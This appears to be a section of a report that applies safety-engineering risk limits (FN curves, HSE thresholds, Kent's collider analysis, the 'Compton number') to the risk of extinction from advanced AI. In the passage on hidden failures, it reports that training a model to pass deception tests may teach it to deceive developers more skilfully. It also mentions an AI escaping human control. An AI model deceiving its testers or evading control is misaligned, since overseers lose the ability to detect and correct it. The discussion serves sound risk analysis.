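Even the mail assistant's worst leaks would harm only a few people at a time. Some AI researchers fear that far more powerful systems could kill billions of people, or everyone. Safety engineering seems to offer an answer here too. If risk is probability combined with severity, a worse harm needs a lower probability, and a catastrophe needs a very low one. The argument has four premises:

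1. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on how probable the harm is and how severe.
2. Every harm has a finite severity, so some probability is low enough to offset it.
3. People can estimate the probability of a catastrophe well enough to show that it is that low.
4. Somebody has the authority to accept the risk that remains.

It follows that a company may release a system that could kill everyone, as long as the chance is small enough.

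It is hard to deny that even extinction has finite severity. If it were infinitely bad, any action with the slightest chance of causing it would be unacceptable. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) consider someone who can't completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. They argue that no plausible mechanism connects the two events, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, and the two chances cancel out.

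Whether a risk is acceptable depends on who bears it and who benefits from it, as well as on its probability and severity. But most of the dispute is about whether anyone can estimate such small probabilities of catastrophe, and whether anyone has the right to accept the risk on behalf of everyone else.

### Limits for accidents that kill many people

Regulators already limit the risk of accidents that kill many people at once. One of their tools is the FN curve, a graph that shows, for each number N, how often engineers expect an accident that kills N or more people.

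The HSE sets its limit at one point on this graph. It considers the risk from a major industrial site intolerable if the chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people is above one in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where people lived around large industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and ministers decided that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. The limit is therefore based on a political judgement about one place, and the HSE warns that it may not be valid for very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

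To apply the limit to accidents of other sizes, someone has to decide how quickly it should fall as the number of deaths rises:

highest tolerable frequency = (1 ÷ 5,000) × (50 ÷ N)^a

If a is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. The HSE used this value in its withdrawn guidance on chemical sites. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* explains that a higher value gives a steeper line, which builds in extra aversion to large accidents. Regulators' criteria vary widely. In its guidance, the HSE noted that researchers had questioned giving large accidents extra weight, and it preferred the expected number of deaths.

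The table extends both kinds of limit far beyond the accidents that the HSE had in mind.

| Deaths | Proportional limit (a = 1), per year | Stricter limit (a = 2), per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2 trillion |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 2 billion billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 128 billion billion |

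The proportional limit for an event that kills everyone is one in 800 billion a year. Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour comes to about one in 114,000 over a year of continuous flying, which is seven million times higher. The exact figures are not very reliable, because they extrapolate from a judgement about 50 deaths to an event with 160 million times as many. But justifying a risk of extinction by existing practice would still require a probability far below any that engineers normally work with.

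Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, derived an even stricter limit from British policy on radioactive waste, which treats as unacceptable any risk above one in a million a year of killing about five people. Scaled up to the world's population, that gives a limit of about one in 10¹⁵ a year. Kent then included future generations. If humanity could otherwise keep roughly its present numbers for another billion years, extinction would mean the loss of about 10¹⁷ lives, and the limit would fall to one in 10²².

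Kent, a physicist, wrote about a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States that some people feared would produce "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert the whole Earth into another form of matter. One group of physicists used astronomical evidence to argue that the chance of this over ten years was below two in 100 million, and described that bound as safe. Multiplying that bound by the world's six billion people gives 120 expected deaths. Kent argued that nobody would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Safety engineers do the same multiplication whenever they compare risks of different sizes, although a leading physicist on the other side called it "absurd". The 120 deaths were an upper bound, however, and the true risk may well have been zero.

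Regulators sometimes ban a hazard rather than look for a low enough probability of harm. Britain banned the manufacture and use of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that turns directly from a solid into a vapour, because controlling people's exposure to it was so difficult. The Health and Safety Executive considers a ban when it can't find a control it is confident would work in practice. It says such cases are rare.

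### Irreversible harm

Engineers usually correct their limits and designs after accidents. If a chemical plant explodes, investigators can find the cause and regulators can tighten the rules for every similar plant. Nobody would be left to make such corrections after human extinction.

Small annual risks also add up when one failure would leave no chance to recover. A refinery with a one-in-10,000 chance each year of killing a worker may eventually kill one, and its owners can then make it safer. If humanity ran the same annual risk of extinction, the chance of dying out would be about 1 per cent over a century, 10 per cent over 1,000 years and 63 per cent over 10,000 years.

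*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* applies this concern to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. It compares AGI with a sensor on the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. The sensor worked the first time, although engineers could not test it there beforehand. They knew what it had to do and in what conditions, used models to predict its performance from its components, and ran laboratory tests to find anything the models had missed. Nobody could specify the tasks and conditions in this way for an AI that founds and runs a company. For example, Jeff Bezos had no plan for a cloud computing business when he started Amazon in 1994, because that kind of business did not yet exist.

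One reply is that AI improves gradually, so developers can learn from small failures before large ones become possible. The essay compares this to testing a nuclear bomb with a tenth of the yield when people fear that the full-sized bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The smaller test won't reassure them, and an AI too weak to escape human control likewise gives limited evidence about one that could.

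A better reply, from a reader of the essay, is that a data centre would run many copies of an AI. If 99.9 per cent of them behaved well, engineers could use redundancy to contain the rest, as they do when they build reliable systems from unreliable parts. This could work if the copies failed independently, but copies of one model share its weaknesses, so a common-cause failure could affect most of them at once.

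Small failures are useful only if people notice them. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (December 2025) distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligent AI.) Developers sometimes test a model by simulating a situation where it could gain by deceiving them. If they train the model to pass such tests, they may teach it to deceive them more skilfully, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one.

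Engineers normally check their probability estimates against experience. They can't do this for extinction because it is irreversible, so the case for a low probability has to rest almost entirely on theory. But irreversibility doesn't prove that every chance of extinction is too high.

### The chance that the estimate is wrong

Suppose a report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that this is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The full probability is

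P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The last term is then one in a million, which makes the risk about 1,000 times higher than the report's figure.

One in 1,000 is probably too low an estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospitals give the wrong dose in about 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations, even though such errors can kill. The physicists who designed the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but they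 had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

The safety argument for the Brookhaven collider also contained a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth and stars having survived billions of years of natural particle collisions. But people can only observe a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom published this objection, which the original experts had missed, five years after the collider started running. Their corrected calculation still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

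When a report gives a middling estimate of a risk, an error could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. But when the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk could be much higher but only slightly lower. The formula also applies to *Probing the Improbable* itself. Ord and colleagues accept this and show that it changes little. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that they were wrong and the report should be taken at face value, the combined estimate would be about one in ten million, still 100 times the report's figure.

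The best protection against a flawed safety argument is to have several independent arguments. When people feared that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN in Switzerland would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth, physicists gave three arguments that it was safe. The first was that such black holes would evaporate. The second was that, even if they didn't evaporate, black holes from the collider could be dangerous while those from natural collisions were harmless only if black holes could quickly lose their electric charge, and known physics suggests that they couldn't. The third was that, even if they could lose their charge, any black holes able to swallow the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to be wrong for the catastrophe to happen.

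By the same method, a single argument with a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed would meet the proportional limit of one in 800 billion only if the chance of extinction given a flaw were below one in 800 million. With three fully independent arguments of this kind, the chance that all were flawed would be one in a billion, and the chance of extinction in that case could be as high as one in 800. But arguments about the same technology are seldom fully independent, because they often share assumptions.

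People can know some very small probabilities. A lottery's organisers know the odds of winning because they built the mechanism that draws the numbers. But the frequency of an accident at a chemical plant may be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, according to HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*. Nobody understands the behaviour of advanced AI as well as engineers understand a chemical plant.

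### Accepting a risk for everyone

No person or company can consent to the risk of extinction on behalf of everyone alive, and future generations can't consent at all. People usually reply that governments and regulators can decide for everyone, as they do with ordinary risks. This worked tolerably well for Canvey Island, because the residents could raise their concerns in Parliament.

No parliament represents everyone a global catastrophe would kill. If an AI company and its national government accept the risk, people in other countries bear it without a vote. Doing nothing also imposes risks without consent, for example on patients who would have benefited from a new drug. But a delay in medical progress, unlike extinction, leaves later generations free to choose differently.

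Kent recommends that people agree on acceptable limits well in advance, and that experts with no stake in the experiment take part in the debate, rather than leaving the decision to the scientists running it. This wouldn't amount to consent, but it would prevent a laboratory from calculating a risk and then deciding that it was acceptable, however high it was. A global limit on the risk from AI would need a similar agreement between governments.

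### A reliability engineer's comparison

MIRI's essay, written by someone who assessed risks at ExxonMobil before turning to AI, compares the risk that experts attribute to AI with risks that people in other fields have accepted. The last column below is this report's own calculation, which assumes a crew of four and a world population of 2.3 billion in 1945 and 8 billion today.

| Case | Figure in the essay | Harm and unit | Expected deaths |
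|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery | About 1 in 10,000 | One death, per year, from a single source of risk | 0.0001 a year |
| Crewed NASA flight | 1 in 270 | Loss of the crew, per mission | 0.015 per mission |
| First atomic bomb | 3 in a million | Everyone, for the whole project | About 7,000 |
| Advanced AI | 5 to 10 per cent | Extinction, for the whole field | 400 to 800 million |

The refinery figure is roughly the average American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash. NASA's figure is the highest risk it will accept; the actual failure rate of crewed launches is closer to 1 per cent, according to the essay. Astronauts know the danger and volunteer for it. The AI figure is the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI experts, which was 5 or 10 per cent depending on how the question was worded.

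These figures measure different things. The refinery's is per year, NASA's is per mission, and the survey's has no fixed period. The survey's figure is a forecast, while the others are limits somebody was willing to accept. The essay acknowledges that the AI figure covers a whole field rather than one project, and that the comparison leaves out the benefits of AI.

The AI figure is still too high when converted to a yearly risk. Spread evenly over a century, a 5 per cent chance of extinction is about one in 2,000 a year. That is five times the refinery's yearly figure, and extinction would kill eight billion people instead of one. The yearly risk is 400 million times the proportional limit. Even if the experts had overestimated it by a factor of a million, the true risk would still be 400 times the limit.

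The engineer concludes that a mature industry facing such a risk would stop work at once. The essay estimates very roughly that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a huge investment in alignment research by another factor of ten. Even with both measures and the higher estimate for the ban, a 5 per cent risk would fall only to one in 20,000, still about 17 times the figure attributed to the atomic bomb project. The essay also criticizes the major AI companies because none has published anything like a concrete estimate of the residual risk from its work.

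### Where "three in a million" comes from

The atomic bomb figure is the most striking in the comparison but has the weakest source. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could start a runaway reaction in the nitrogen of the air. Arthur Compton, who directed part of the bomb project, heard about this from Robert Oppenheimer. In a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, the novelist Pearl Buck described an interview with Compton.

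Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the relevant passages. Buck quoted Compton as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity. Buck gave the threshold only in paraphrase, writing that Compton would not have proceeded if the chance of that had been more than "approximately three in one million", and that calculation had put it slightly lower.

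No known calculation produced the probability that Compton reportedly gave Buck for the bomb igniting the atmosphere. A 1946 report by three Manhattan Project scientists showed that the burning air would always lose energy faster than it gained it, and gave no probability. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, later wrote that ignition was "simply impossible". In an interview published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015), Bethe said that Compton had never seen the calculations and that Buck had completely misunderstood him. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, because he never corrected it in public. When Kent asked about it in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

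The number has nonetheless become a benchmark. According to *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025), people now call it the "Compton number". It is at best one man's recollection of what he would have tolerated during a world war, so nobody should treat it as an established limit. It is also permissive, at more than two million times the proportional limit.

The physicists studied how a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and concluded that the mechanism could not work, rather than deciding that the risk was small enough to accept. The 1946 report left open a "distant" chance that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and recommended more research. AI developers have no comparable theory to show that a powerful system could not cause a catastrophe.

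### Doubts about the AI estimates

Many critics reject figures such as 5 per cent as ungrounded, because there is no record from which to calculate a rate and experts in building AI are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects. The survey's results support this criticism, since changing the question's wording could double the median estimate.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that decision-makers often have to rely on rough judgements by experts. Engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke up in 1986. If the lack of data makes an estimate of 5 per cent unjustifiable, it also rules out an estimate of one in 800 billion, which the argument for accepting a catastrophic risk needs. The critics are right that a survey can't show how large the risk is, but their objection doesn't show that it is small.

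A related worry is that anyone could block a technology by inventing a terrible outcome and giving it a tiny probability. Philosophers call this "Pascal's mugging". *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. It also matters whether someone can describe a plausible way for the catastrophe to happen, as they can for AI but not for dropping a pencil.

Other critics point to the benefits that people would lose through delay. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI could eventually halve that number, so that each year of delay cost 30 million lives. A one-year delay would then be worthwhile, counting only people alive today, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than

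30 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.00375, or about 0.4 percentage points

A company could argue on this basis that getting the benefits a year sooner justifies a 0.3 per cent chance of extinction. That is billions of times the proportional limit, which ignores benefits. But if the 10¹⁷ future lives in Kent's calculation count equally, the break-even point falls to about one in three billion. The answer therefore depends mostly on how much weight future people get and on whether a delay would make AI safer. If developers learned nothing during a year's delay, it would lead to deaths without preventing any. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* adds that humanity has less reason to gamble than a patient with a fatal disease, because it faces no looming threat that only superintelligence could avert.

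Some people expect AI to change the world more slowly, through many separate products and institutions that have time to adapt. On this view, most failures will be like the mail assistant's, and companies can measure and correct them. Current evidence gives this view some support. One reader of *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* observes that much of the safety work on today's models consists of writing long specifications for their behavior, and another thinks these specifications have made the models fairly easy to align.

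The disagreement is partly about whether future systems will resemble these models closely enough for the experience to carry over. The essay counters that a car can be 99.99 per cent reliable on a warm, dry indoor track and still fail at high speed in cold rain. If progress is slow, developers will be able to test systems in moderately harder conditions first, and could compare the frequency of small and medium-sized accidents with what their risk models predict. Ord and colleagues recommend this kind of check for any estimate of a rare disaster. It would give an early sign that an estimate was wrong, if large failures have the same causes as small ones.
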